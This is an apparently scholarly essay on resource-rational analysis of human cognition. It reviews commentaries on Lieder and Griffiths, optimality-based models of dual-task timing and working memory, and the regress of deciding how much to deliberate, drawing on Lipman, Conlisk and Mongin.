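Lieder and Griffiths set out the general approach, resource-rational analysis, in a 2020 paper that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 25 commentaries and their reply. In one commentary, Davis and Marcus, who had earlier criticised the everyday prediction studies, objected that the approach rationalises people's irrationality. They argued that a serious version of the theory must claim that people strike the best possible balance between effort and the quality of their decisions, which they considered plainly false. They also argued that limits on computation do not explain many ordinary failures of memory, and that the theory reveals little about which tasks people will find easy.

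Lieder and Griffiths replied that proving people rational had never been the goal, and that assuming optimality can be useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational. They added that a resource-rational person would not always balance effort and quality perfectly, since perfect metareasoning is out of reach. Such a person would sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink. Resource-rationality depends on how well a way of thinking performs on average across the situations a person is adapted to, so a few mistakes in particular situations cannot refute it.

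This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a single error as a refutation, but it also lets successes count for more than failures. Researchers test the approach one laboratory task at a time and count good fits in its favour. If failures on similar tasks do not count against it, because the same strategy might work better in life generally, then the successes should not count for much either. To avoid this problem, a modeller can specify in advance the range of situations in which the strategy is supposed to do well.

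Davis and Marcus also accused Lieder and Griffiths of reviewing only favourable evidence. Lieder and Griffiths denied this, pointing out that their review included cases in which people departed from the resource-rational optimum. But they accepted that researchers might avoid studying behaviour that looks hopelessly irrational, or leave unsuccessful analyses unpublished. They had seen no evidence of this, though unpublished analyses are hard to detect.

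Lieder and Griffiths's answer to another commentary shows how readily a modeller can accommodate an awkward finding. Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described an illusion in which one heavy box feels heavier on its own than together with two light boxes, which is impossible if people add up the weights. Lieder and Griffiths suggested that people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards its usual value, and multiply the two. They assumed that the usual volume lies between the volumes of one box and three, and the usual density between the densities of the heavy box and the whole set.

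Whether this reproduces the illusion depends on where the usual values lie in those ranges. Suppose, using invented weights, that the heavy box weighs 250 grams and all three boxes together weigh 310. If the usual values are in the middle and pull each estimate halfway, the model gives about 320 grams for the heavy box and 350 for the set, so there is no illusion. With the same pull, but a usual volume of 2.8 boxes and a usual density of 110 grams per box, it gives 342 grams for the heavy box and about 309 for the set, which reproduces the illusion. The explanation may be correct, but the fit can't support it until someone measures what people expect of boxes.

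### When a method becomes a claim about people

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev accepted resource-rational analysis as a method but worried that it can turn into the claim that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that the method cannot prove this claim. The distinction between method and claim matters for the anchoring paper, which moves from a successful prediction about incentives to the suggestion that anchoring may not be a bias.

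A stricter test of whether people are resource-rational would use a model with no free parameters. Researchers would measure people's knowledge, goals, available strategies and cognitive costs separately, calculate the best behaviour, and compare it with what people do. The bus experiments controlled people's knowledge and set the rewards, but did not measure the cost of a mental step or the value people place on being right. Because those two quantities are free parameters, a close match would show that people might be optimal for some values of them, and a mismatch might show only that the researchers had guessed those values wrongly.

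Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes argued that the approach needs a principled theory of subjective utility, meaning what an outcome is worth to the person and not only what the experimenter pays. They also argued that utility should depend on the person's internal state. For example, someone who learns something from a problem may have gained from it even if their answer earned no points.

Lieder and Griffiths agreed that modellers need such a theory. They thought their definition could already accommodate internal states, since better knowledge is valuable when it improves later decisions. This is sensible, but the modeller must then also estimate how valuable that knowledge is. If people in the bus task took extra time because they were learning about the timetable, their slowness could be optimal even if their time was so valuable that the delay would otherwise be wasteful.

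### What counts as a resource

Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford argued that modellers have no principled way to decide which resources are limited, so existing models make very different assumptions. The cost may be time in one model, information storage in another, and the energy that nerve cells use in a third. They also asked whether the anchoring model and similar models subtract a cost from a benefit, as the general definition requires.

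Lieder and Griffiths answered that the anchoring model does, because it maximises expected reward minus the value of the time spent. Another of their models instead sets a fixed limit on the number of outcomes a person imagines. They treat this as a special case in which all available strategies cost the same.

The mathematics allows this, but the two kinds of limit lead to different predictions. In the halving example, a person who stops after three steps might have a cost of 5 points per step or might be unable to take more than three. If the penalty for error doubles, the first assumption predicts a fourth step and the second predicts no change. A modeller who chooses between them after seeing the result can fit either outcome. Experiments that vary the penalty can test the chosen assumption if the modeller commits to it beforehand.

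Several commentators proposed ways to restrict the choice. Christopher Bates and colleagues wanted modellers to express every limit as channel capacity, the amount of information a system can transmit. Lieder and Griffiths thought this could provide a common language for limits on what the mind represents, but not for limits on how much it can do with a representation. They regarded limited time and limited working memory as different constraints that need different measures. This is plausible, but it leaves the modeller free to decide which constraint matters in a given task.

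Adam Sanborn and colleagues proposed sampling, in which the mind considers possible answers one at a time, as a basic operation that models could share. This would suit the anchoring model, whose steps are already similar, and the time each sample takes provides a natural cost of thinking. Cvetomir Dimov suggested taking limits from a cognitive architecture, a computer model of the whole mind built to explain many tasks, such as ACT-R, which Anderson helped create. Limits taken from such a model would at least not come from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Lieder and Griffiths welcomed both proposals but thought that existing architectures may leave out some of the limits that matter.

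They also pointed to their existing rule that modellers must base limits on evidence or test them, but the rule is useful only if the evidence is independent of the original fit. Yet Lieder and Griffiths agreed with Dimov that assuming optimality can help to identify the limits. If people use the best available strategy, researchers can infer from their behaviour which limits would make that strategy best, just as they can infer a cost between 4 and 8 from people stopping after three steps. They cannot then use the same three steps to confirm that people stop at the best point. To test that, they could estimate the cost of a step at one penalty for error and, without refitting it, predict how far people will adjust at several other penalties.

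## Doing two tasks at once: when assuming optimality makes a theory easier to refute

The anchoring studies didn't measure how much time or effort a mental step takes, so almost any stopping point could be optimal. Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009), in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, dealt with a similar problem in research on doing two tasks at once. They measured each person's speed and variability in one condition, calculated which strategy would earn that person the most points, and used that strategy to predict behaviour in other conditions. Assuming optimality in this way leaves the modeller with fewer choices.

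### Two signals in quick succession

In one of the reanalysed experiments, people heard a tone and pressed one key if it was high and another if it was low. Between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds after the tone, a pattern appeared, and they pressed a key to classify it. People were told to answer the tone first. The gap made little difference to how quickly they answered the tone, but the shorter it was, the longer they took to classify the pattern after it appeared. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The Psychonomic Society's *Getting through the bottleneck is first-come, first-served* describes the same delay when people judge the colour of a shape and the first letter of a spoken word.

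According to the serial theory, the mind can choose only one response at a time, and this bottleneck makes the second decision wait for the first. David Meyer and David Kieras argued instead that people can make both decisions in parallel, but hold back the second answer to avoid responding in the wrong order.

Making the second task harder seemed to offer a way to decide between the theories. Suppose a confusing rule adds 80 ms to the second decision. With a bottleneck, that decision starts late and still takes 80 ms longer, so the answer comes 80 ms later at any gap. If people are instead holding the answer back, some of the extra 80 ms passes while they would have been waiting anyway, so the confusing rule delays the answer less at short gaps. In four experiments by Eric Schumacher and colleagues, the effect of difficulty was on average 32 to 44 ms smaller at the shortest gap than at the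 longest, which seemed to support the parallel theory.

But in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, Byrne and Anderson (2001) fitted the same four experiments with a serial model built in ACT-R. Its typical error was only 10 to 19 ms, and it reproduced the smaller effect of difficulty. In three further experiments with more demanding tasks, they found no sign that people were thinking about both tasks at once.

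### How the choice of strategy produced the fit

Both theories could fit the delay partly because the modellers chose the strategy. Meyer and Kieras fitted the length of the wait to the data. Byrne and Anderson programmed one way of coordinating the two tasks. Howes and colleagues rebuilt the serial model with 12 ways of coordinating them, which differed in whether the second task waited and what it waited for.

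Howes and colleagues set the model's timings to match performance at the 1,000 ms gap, as Byrne and Anderson had done, and all 12 strategies gave similar results at that gap. At the 50 ms gap, the predictions for the hard version of one experiment ranged from under 500 ms to over 700 ms. Depending on which strategies people used for the easy and hard versions, the effect of difficulty could shrink by 84 ms or grow by 9 ms. The serial model could therefore have fitted the experiment whether or not the effect of difficulty shrank. They concluded that the good fit came from the strategies Byrne and Anderson had programmed, and that the theory did not explain why people would use those strategies.

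### Choosing the strategy by its payoff

Schumacher and colleagues had told people exactly what good performance was worth. A correct pair of answers in the right order earned

points = (100 − T<sub>1</sub>/10) + (100 − T<sub>2</sub>/10),

where T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> are the two response times in milliseconds. Answering in 400 and 600 ms would therefore earn 100 points. A mistake or a reversed order lost 100. People also earned 1,000 points per block of trials if the gap barely affected how fast they answered the first signal, which discouraged them from holding back both answers and giving them together. They saw their scores as they went along and received money according to their points.

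A simplified example shows how these payoffs determine the best wait. Suppose that, without a deliberate wait, both answers would be ready at the same time on average, and the interval between them would follow a bell curve. Every 10 ms of waiting loses a point. A reversal loses about 200 points, which includes the penalty and the 100 points the pair would have earned.

| Wait | Expected loss if the interval has a standard deviation of 50 ms | Expected loss if the standard deviation is 100 ms |
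|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 50 ms | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| 100 ms | **14.6** | 41.7 |
| 150 ms | 15.3 | 28.4 |
| 200 ms | 20.0 | **24.6** |
| 250 ms | 25.0 | 26.2 |

The best waits are about 118 ms for the steadier person and 204 ms for the more variable one. A modeller can calculate both without knowing how long either person actually waited.

Howes and colleagues did this with a more detailed model. They took the stages of each task and their default durations from Meyer and Kieras, then adjusted the durations and their variability to match each person's answers at the 1,000 ms gap. They listed 99 strategies, combining three points where the second task could pause with 33 pause lengths. For each person, they simulated thousands of trials, selected the strategy that earned the most, and used it to predict the answers at gaps of 50, 150, 250 and 500 ms. They did not adjust anything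 to fit the data at those four gaps.

### What the predictions ruled out

In the fourth experiment, people answered the first signal by speaking and the second by pressing a key, so the two movements did not interfere with each other. The model assumed that people could make both decisions at once. In the hard version, it correctly predicted 17 of the 24 average response times at the shorter gaps (four for each of six people). It also correctly predicted that one person would show almost no delay. That person's response times varied the least, and their answers to the first signal were the fastest relative to the second, so they had little need to wait.

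The model also accounted for 66% of the differences between people in that experiment. In the other three, which required two hand movements, it accounted for only 2%, 27% and 8%, although people differed less in those experiments. Two of the 30 people analysed were slower at the shortest gap than if they had done one task after the other.

Howes and colleagues then changed the assumed processing limits, recalculated the best strategies and compared the predictions.

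| Assumed limits | Typical error in experiments 1 to 4 (ms) | Group results predicted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable timing | 67, 46, 93, 41 | 2 |
| Variable timing, and hand movements that interfere | 62, 35, 80, 41 | 5 |
| Both of these, and only one decision at a time | 51, 29, 72, 30 | 7 |

The results ruled out two extreme strategies: never waiting, and always finishing one task before starting the other. They also counted strongly against variable timing as the only limit. The evidence for a bottleneck is weaker, since the model without one predicted five of the eight results. All three versions predicted some delay at short gaps, so the delay alone does not show that a bottleneck exists. Miller, Ulrich and Rolke (2004), in *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing*, likewise calculated that working on one task at a time is more efficient under a wide range of conditions.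 People might therefore work serially even if they could work on both tasks at once.

The models did not match one result central to the dispute. Without a bottleneck, the model predicted that the effect of difficulty would shrink by 82 to 142 ms, at least 38 ms too much in every experiment. Adding the bottleneck helped a little, but the prediction then matched only the fourth experiment. Howes and colleagues suggest that some people needed more practice, or that some of the assumed durations were wrong. The first suggestion has some support, because people were still improving between the last two sessions of the second and third experiments. But a modeller could use either suggestion to excuse a failed prediction.

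Assuming optimality therefore stops the modeller from choosing a strategy, but the modeller can still choose the limits and the utility function. Howes and colleagues assumed that people cared only about the points, which is more reasonable in their experiment than in most because the points brought money and regular feedback. The model would still have been easier to test if they had varied the payoffs. In the example, doubling the penalty for a reversal should lengthen the steadier person's wait from about 118 to 132 ms. Janssen, Brumby and colleagues later gave people explicit payoffs for typing while tracking a moving target, in *Identifying optimum performance trade-offs using a cognitively bounded rational analysis model*. People changed how they switched between the tasks when tracking became harder.

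### Learning from the gaps

Howes and colleagues began without a bottleneck and tried adding one when the predictions were wrong. The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends this order of work as a general method in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, arguing that the main reason to calculate optimal behaviour is to find out where people depart from it. If two students give the same right answer in an exam, they may both have known it, but the same wrong answer suggests that one copied the other. Similarly, many mental processes could produce optimal behaviour, but fewer could produce a particular pattern of errors.

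Fleig-Goldstein compares this to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers calculated how Uranus should move under Newton's laws, found that it strayed from this path, and worked out that an unseen planet could be pulling on it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a gap between prediction and observation rarely has only one possible explanation. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but the orbit differed from their prediction because Newton's theory was slightly wrong. They could check for both planets with a telescope, whereas psychologists often have no comparable way to check for a cognitive limit.

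Adam Sanborn and colleagues, for example, tried several shortcuts for the impossible calculation in Anderson's model of categories. They found that people behaved most like a program that keeps one possible grouping of the objects, drawn at random according to its probability. Icard's simulations showed that a program keeping ten groupings would predict better, but that keeping two instead of one added only 1 to 2% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong prediction. Keeping one is therefore optimal if the effort of keeping a second outweighs that gain. So far the only evidence for such effort is the behaviour it explains. Fleig-Goldstein says future research should next add this effort to models of other behaviour and see whether they predict better.

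### Why start with the fewest constraints

*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this method. Fleig-Goldstein counts anything in a person's psychology that impairs performance at a task as a constraint, so everyone is resource-rational by definition. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that this makes the assumption that people are resource-rational unfalsifiable, as Griffiths and colleagues had said of the Bayesian framework, but considers this an advantage because experiments then test only claims about which constraints people have.

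Under this definition, calling someone resource-rational does not praise their thinking. One of Fleig-Goldstein's examples of a constraint is considering too few possibilities despite having the resources to consider more, which most people would call using one's resources badly.

The argument for starting with few constraints depends on the fact that data can refute the hypothesis that a limit is absent, but not the hypothesis that one exists. Suppose the question is whether people have a memory limit that affects how well they recall lists. If they recall a list of 20 words perfectly, both hypotheses survive, because the limit might appear at 21. If they fail at 21 because of their memory, the hypothesis that there is no limit is refuted.

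The same applies to each further constraint. A straight line is simpler than a curve because a clear bend in the data would refute the line, while points on a line never rule out a slight bend. Likewise, people who do as well as their memory allows might still have a second constraint that has not yet affected their performance, such as the effort of considering each possibility. If they do worse than their memory allows, memory cannot be their only constraint. When each hypothesis in a series adds a constraint to the one before, Fleig-Goldstein recommends accepting the hypothesis that fits the data with the fewest constraints. A researcher who follows this rule eventually reaches the truth and never abandons it.

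By contrast, suppose a researcher assumes both constraints from the start. If memory is the only real constraint, no result will refute the other one, so a researcher who keeps assuming it will stay wrong. If the researcher instead drops the second constraint after a long run of results that memory alone could explain, a harder task may then show that it was real, and the researcher will have to return to the original assumption.

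### When the argument applies

The ordering applies only when one hypothesis adds constraints to another. It cannot rank a memory limit against a limit on the energy available for thinking, because neither includes the other. Many disputes over resource-rational models are between hypotheses like these. In the anchoring example, a penalty for each step and a fixed maximum number of steps could both explain why someone stops after three, and the rule does not determine which to try first.

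The proof also requires that making one observation never prevents another, but a person who has learned a list cannot go back and learn it for the first time under different conditions. Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing new people and studying features that people share. This may hide differences between people, which mattered in the fourth two-signal experiment, where the best pauses for the easy version ranged from 25 to 100 ms across people. Howes and colleagues could study individuals because each person gave many similar answers after practice.

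Another condition is that constraints only accumulate, so no later finding can overturn an established one. Fleig-Goldstein meets this condition by defining each constraint relative to a particular task and environment. But researchers can be wrong about the task. Choosing the 2 in Wason's experiment reveals a constraint if people are trying to apply logic, but it may reveal none if they are looking for information about a rule that concerns rare things.

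The optimum also depends on which ways of thinking the modeller considers. Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that modellers usually fix how the mind represents uncertainty and then look only for the best procedure, so they solve only half of the problem. A modeller who allowed other representations might find a better solution, and people who had seemed optimal would then fall short of it.

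Fleig-Goldstein guarantees that the method will eventually reach the truth, but does not specify how much data this will take, and the researcher cannot tell when it has happened. The argument also treats an observation that conflicts with the model as a definite refutation, whereas a slow answer or forgotten word in a real experiment may just be a lapse of attention. It is a good reason to try simpler models first, but not much reason to trust the current model's predictions.

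### Memory with a price instead of a limit

People remember each item less precisely when they have to remember more of them. Van den Berg and Ma (2018), in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, proposed that remembering precisely uses resources, and that people use only as much as is worthwhile. The obvious alternative is that the items share a fixed memory capacity. Van den Berg and Ma analysed nine datasets from experiments in which people saw up to eight coloured or tilted items and then reported the colour or tilt of one.

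For an item that the experimenter will ask about with probability p, the best precision J is the one that minimises

p × c(J) + λ × J.

Here c(J) is the expected loss from an error and λ is the penalty per unit of precision. When there are more items, each is less likely to be the one that matters, so its optimal precision is lower. With invented values of e<sup>−J</sup> for c(J) and 0.1 for λ, the optimal precision is the natural logarithm of p/0.1.

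| Number of items | Chance of a question about each | Best precision per item | Total precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.92 | 3.67 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0.22 | 1.79 |

The model predicts that the total memory resource people use rises and then falls as the number of items increases. If capacity were fixed, the total would stay the same, and in the most successful earlier models it could rise or fall, but not both. Van den Berg and Ma estimated the total separately for each number of items, without assuming that people were optimal. In the four experiments that allowed the comparison, the total was higher for three items than for one or six, as the model predicted.

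This is good evidence against a fixed total, even though the model has three adjustable numbers per person, including λ. The fitted λ averaged about 0.0004 in one experiment on colour memory and 0.048 in another. These figures are hard to compare because the penalty for an error also varied, but they show how little the theory constrains λ in advance.

Van den Berg and Ma then used the first six datasets, in which every item was equally likely to matter, to predict the other three, in which some items mattered more. They predicted that total precision would peak when the probability of a question about each item was 0.358, and people's peaks averaged 0.384. This match is weak evidence for the model, because each person's peak could fall only on one of the few probabilities tested, and peaks falling on these at random would have averaged about 0.37. A direct comparison on the same data was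 also close to a tie. The resource-rational model fitted 27 people better, and a model that divided a fixed total optimally between the items fitted the other 20 better.

The model also has to account for two studies in which people were no more precise when the experimenter demanded smaller errors. Van den Berg and Ma showed that, with certain settings, their model predicts almost no difference between the conditions, because the drawbacks of extra precision would roughly cancel its benefits. They had not measured those drawbacks in the two studies, so this shows only that the model can accommodate the result. Another finding is harder to accommodate. When people knew they would have to report all six items, they seemed to remember only about half of them. The model predicts that people will remember either all of the equally important items or none, so van den Berg and Ma acknowledge that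 they would need a further assumption to explain this.

### Making shortcuts less useful

People may also appear limited because a task rewards shortcuts. Yeon and Rahnev showed people 49 circles in four colours for half a second and asked which colour was the most common, sometimes offering all four colours as answers and sometimes only two. People's choices suggested that they kept track of only the colour that seemed most common. But the most common colour was always among the options, so people had little reason to remember the rest.

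Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, changed the task over three experiments, each with 30 new people. They added questions that left out the most common colour, such as whether there were more green or red circles in a mainly white display. They compared three models, in which people remember the one colour that seems most common, the top two, or all four. They used the questions with four options, for which all three models predict the same answer, to estimate how clearly people saw the colours, and the questions with two options to compare the models. The table gives each model's average score relative to the best one, where lower is better. Lee and colleagues treat differences below 3 as too small to favour either model.

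| Experiment | Circles of each colour | Top colour only | Top two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original questions | 16, 11, 11, 11 | **0** | 0.85 | 2.15 |
| 2, original questions | 20, 17, 9, 3 | 7.97 | **0** | 5.17 |
| 3, new questions | 23, 19, 6, 1 | 72.83 | 27.60 | **0** |

In the second experiment, remembering two colours was enough for almost every question. In the third, half the questions were about the two least common colours, and people who had remembered only the two most common would have had to guess on those. The best model therefore changed in the way a resource-rational account predicts. But Lee and colleagues did not measure the effort of remembering colours or calculate which strategy was best given that effort. They also changed the colours and questions together, so the shift could partly reflect how clearly the questions separated the models.

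A comparison within the second experiment avoids this problem. Half of the people began with the original questions and half with a version that included the new ones. On the new questions, the two-colour model fit far better than the four-colour model for people who had begun with the original questions (by 18.26), but only slightly better for the others (by 1.21). Since both groups saw the same kinds of displays and questions, the difference suggests that people carried over a shortcut they had learned earlier.

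The third experiment shows that people can use information about more than two colours, but not that they remember all four. Someone who remembers only the three most common colours would always make the same choices as someone who remembers all four, because if one of the two options is missing from memory, it must be the less common one. These choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

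## The regress: what it costs to decide how much to think

Howes and colleagues worked out how long each person should wait between two answers, and van den Berg and Ma worked out how precisely people should remember a colour. Both models assume that people arrive at the best policy, and neither accounts for the effort of finding it. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern expected utility theory, saw a difficulty with leaving this effort out. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so someone betting on a remote digit of π should calculate it, which is possible in principle. But the calculation might cost more than the bet could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Lipman (1991) opens *How to Decide How to Decide How to* with this question and argues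 that there is no paradox.

### A bet on a prime number

In Lipman's example, a person can take $100 or choose a gamble that depends on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person can see the number, so they have all the information they need, but they do not know what it implies.

Suppose they think the number is equally likely to be prime or not. The gamble is then worth $100 on average, the same as the sure payment. If they work out the answer first, they can take the $100 when the number is prime and the $200 when it is not, which gives

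1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $200 = $150.

The calculation is therefore worth up to $50. If it costs less than that in time and effort, they should do it.

But they may not know what the calculation costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $20 if their calculator can handle such a long number and $90 if it cannot, with an even chance of each. The average cost is $55, so they should take the $100 without calculating. If they could first find out which cost applies, they would calculate half the time, for a net $130, and take the $100 the other half. This averages $115, so finding out is worth up to $15. They could look it up in the manual, but they may not know what that costs either. If it is equally likely to cost $5 or $35, the average is $20, which is more than the $15 it is worth, but they should pay up to $5 to learn which. They may not know the cost of learning that either, so the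 same problem comes up again at each step.

The amounts fall quickly here, from $50 to $15 to $5, which suggests that a sensible person could soon stop. But they do not always fall this quickly. Someone who is 99% sure that the calculation is free, but fears it might cost $10,000, should pay up to $49.50 to find out before starting.

### Why assume optimal choice at the second level?

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, introduces a notation for the regress. P is the original problem, such as whether to take the $100 or the gamble. F(P) adds the cost of thinking about P, so the person must also choose how much to think. F²(P) adds the cost of thinking about F(P), and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths's definition of the best strategy for a given brain and their anchoring model are both versions of F(P).

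Critics object to the step from P to F(P). A modeller introduces F(P) because people cannot find the best answer to P, or cannot find it without too much effort, but then assumes that they find the best answer to F(P). Conlisk asks why they should be able to, given that F(P) is often the more complicated problem. In the example, choosing well in P requires only the fact about the number, while choosing well in F(P) requires the odds, the value of knowing the answer and the cost of getting it. If the modeller admits that F(P) is also too hard, the same question arises about F²(P).

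Economists knew of the regress long before they studied it closely. Savage wrote in 1954 that treating calculation as a choice probably led to "fruitless and endless regression". Sidney Winter suspected in 1975 that an optimisation that accounted for its own costs would run into the logical difficulties of self-reference. Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that people must at some point decide by intuition. Yet by 1996 Conlisk could find only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail.

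Conlisk advises studying P and F(P) and, at least at first, ignoring the rest. P is the question of what the perfect decision is, and F(P) is the question of how much effort to put into approximating it. Both are natural questions about behaviour, whereas F²(P) seems convoluted. This is a reasonable place to start, but the levels can lead to different predictions. Suppose that looking up the cost of the calculation takes $10 worth of effort and the other figures stay the same.

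| Problem the person solves | What the person does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| P | Chooses as if they already knew whether the number is prime | $150 |
| F(P) | Takes the $100 without calculating | $100 |
| F²(P) | Looks up the cost, then calculates only if it is $20 | $105 |

A modeller who picks the level after watching the person can fit any of these. Where the series stops is therefore another assumption that can make a model flexible, even when the modeller has measured every cost.

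### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman treats imperfect rationality as not knowing everything that follows from what one knows. People who know the rules of arithmetic can still regard something logically impossible as possible. For example, they may think a number could be prime when it has a factor they have not found. In Lipman's model, thinking consists of ruling out such possibilities.

The modeller first lists the available actions and everything the person doesn't know about them. The modeller then adds every way the person could reduce that uncertainty before acting, such as testing the number on a computer or looking for small factors. The person may also be unsure how well these methods work or what they cost, so the modeller adds this new uncertainty and every way of reducing it, such as buying a book of algorithms, and then repeats the procedure.

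The question is whether the list ever stops growing. Let U(O) be everything the person is unsure about concerning a set of options O, and let D be the operation that lists all the ways of acting or of thinking and then acting under that uncertainty. Lipman looks for a set of options with

O = D(U(O)).

Such a set is called a fixed point, because applying the procedure to it gives back the same set. It would contain every way of thinking about its own contents. A fixed point is easy to find if the person is never unsure or has no means of thinking further, but either assumption removes the problem Lipman wants to solve.

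Including every finite level (1, 2, 3 and so on) is generally not enough. Even if the modeller lists every option from all of these levels, a person could plan to think about the uncertainty at the first level, then the second, then the third, and so on without end. This plan draws on infinitely many levels, so it does not appear at any finite one, and the modeller has to add it. Limiting the number of steps does not always help. If one calculation has infinitely many possible results, a plan could still use infinitely many levels by sending the person to a different one for each result, even though no branch takes more than two steps.

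The series can continue with transfinite numbers, which count past infinity. After all the finite levels comes level ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Lipman proves that the list of plans stops growing if the series is long enough. Each calculation has a limited range of possible results, which limits how many ways a plan can branch. That range may be infinite, but some infinities are larger than others, so Lipman can choose a series so long that no single plan draws on levels all the way up it. Every plan that a person could form at the end of the series therefore already appears at an earlier level.

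The main version of the proof limits how many aspects of the uncertainty a single calculation can depend on, although this limit may be infinite. Without the limit, there would always be more possible calculations than the person's uncertainty could cover. The proof also requires that adding new options does not change how the person sees the old ones. The finite levels are enough if each calculation has finitely many possible results and depends on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and if no plan exceeds a fixed number of steps. These stricter conditions may well suit real people, who have limited time. Lipman prefers to do without them because many problems have no obvious last moment for one more calculation.

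Lipman says explicitly that the modeller, not the person being modelled, works through this series, to describe completely the person's options and how the person sees them. The person takes the option that looks best before any calculation, which may be to act at once or to start calculating.

### What the person is said to perceive

Lipman argues that once the description is complete, the modeller must assume that people choose what they perceive to be best. Their perceptions may be badly wrong, but it is hard to see why someone would consider one option the best and deliberately take another. This gives an answer to Conlisk's question. People can be optimal at the second level without any special skill, because "optimal" now means best according to their own impressions.

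This is a much weaker claim than the one most resource-rational models make. Lieder and Griffiths define the best strategy by its actual expected results and costs, or by those implied by what the person has learned. In Lipman's account, a person who takes the $100 because they wrongly believe that testing the number would take years can still count as optimal. The theorem therefore does not justify assuming that people use the strategy with the best actual balance of benefits and costs.

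It also makes optimality compatible with almost any choice. A modeller can find a suitable perception for each response to the prime-number bet:

| What the person does | A perception that makes it best |
|---|---|
| Takes the $100 at once | The odds are even and calculating costs more than $50 |
| Takes the gamble at once | Very few 500-digit numbers are prime |
| Calculates first | The odds are even and calculating costs $20 |
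| Calculates, finds that the number is not prime, and takes the $100 anyway | The calculator is probably wrong |

The second perception is accurate, since only about 1 in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime. For someone who knows only this about the number, the gamble is worth almost $200, and checking first is worth only about 9 cents. So the same person facing the same bet should pay up to $50 to calculate, or almost nothing, depending on what they believe about primes.

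Assuming that people choose the best option therefore rules out nothing until the modeller specifies how they perceive the problem. Lipman acknowledges that the theorem proves a suitable description exists without showing how to construct it. A complete theory would start with the objective problem, derive how the person perceives it, and then derive the choice, but Lipman's takes the perceptions as given and derives only the choice.

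The missing step is difficult because the way a problem is presented can affect what people notice. Lipman imagines a game in which a player has 45,000 strategies, written in rows. If the second strategy is always better than the first, the player will probably notice and avoid the first, but may well miss the better strategy if it is in row 20,000. The two lists are mathematically equivalent, so a theory of perceptions would need to account for the order of the rows.

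Measuring a person's perceptions would make the model testable. Suppose a person says beforehand that the odds are even and that they would pay $30 to avoid the effort of calculating. If the sure payment is s and the gamble pays either nothing or 2s, the calculation is worth s/2. The person should therefore calculate when s is above $60 and not when it is below. This prediction could easily fail, but it depends on the two measurements and on the assumption that they stay the same as the prize grows, none of which comes from Lipman's theorem.

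### A regress that does not settle

Lipman enlarges the set of options until there is nothing to add. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, instead asks whether the recommended decision stays the same as the costs of each further level of deliberation are added. Mongin concludes that it sometimes changes, and that optimising can then be positively irrational.

An infinite regress can be harmless. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if an intelligent act required intelligent planning, the planning would require earlier planning, and so on, which he considered absurd. Mongin replies that game theorists routinely assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on forever. This assumption is harmless because game theorists can also define it without an endless series. A regress of decisions is similarly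 harmless if, from some level up, every level supports the same decision.

Mongin tests this with a model of a firm, adapted from more abstract work with Bernard Walliser. The firm decides how much labour to hire at each wage, and pays programmers that same wage to work out the answer. Suppose it should hire 20 people when the wage is low and 10 when it is high (the figures are invented). At the first level, the best rule is "hire 20 if the wage is low and 10 if it is high". Mongin then assumes that rules with more distinct decisions cost more. So "always hire 20" gives the same result more cheaply when the wage is low, as does "always hire 10" when it is high.

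The best second-level rule is therefore "use 'always hire 20' if the wage is low and 'always hire 10' if it is high". But this rule also contains two distinct decisions, so once the firm counts its cost, a simpler rule replaces it at the third level. The same happens at every later level. The series settles only if the firm should hire the same number of people at every wage.

This is less damaging than it first appears. If all rules with a single decision cost the same, the firm in the example still hires 20 people at the low wage and 10 at the high wage at every level. Only the rule behind the hiring keeps changing, so an economist's predictions of employment would be unaffected. The cost assumption is also odd, because the cost depends on the number of decisions in a rule and not on the work of discovering that 20 is the right number. With other costs, the decision might change from level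 to level, and Mongin notes that the regress would behave quite differently if the wage did not affect the costs at every level.

Mongin considers three ways of dismissing the objection. The first is to call the regress irrelevant. Mongin answers that someone who recommends a principle should check that it still gives the same advice when applied to its own use. The second is to say that people cannot think about more than a few levels. Mongin replies that they then do not optimise at every level, so the theory is not really an optimising one. The third is to say that people optimise at the higher levels without knowing it. Mongin replies that the theorist must still define the costs at those levels, and so faces the regress after all.

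The last defence is that every principle of decision leads to a regress. Mongin agrees, but points out that some regresses settle on a decision. A firm could optimise up to the third level and keep that decision at every later level. This might be a poor policy, but it would not undermine itself. Mongin argues that the burden of proof is on defenders of optimisation, but does not claim to have proved that optimisation is impossible.

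### When stopping is reasonable

Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of limited rationality, suggested that people often take the first option they find that is good enough. Some philosophers have hoped that this would end the regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, doubts it, because people must still decide what counts as good enough, in what order to search, and when to lower their standards, and they could deliberate about each of these too.

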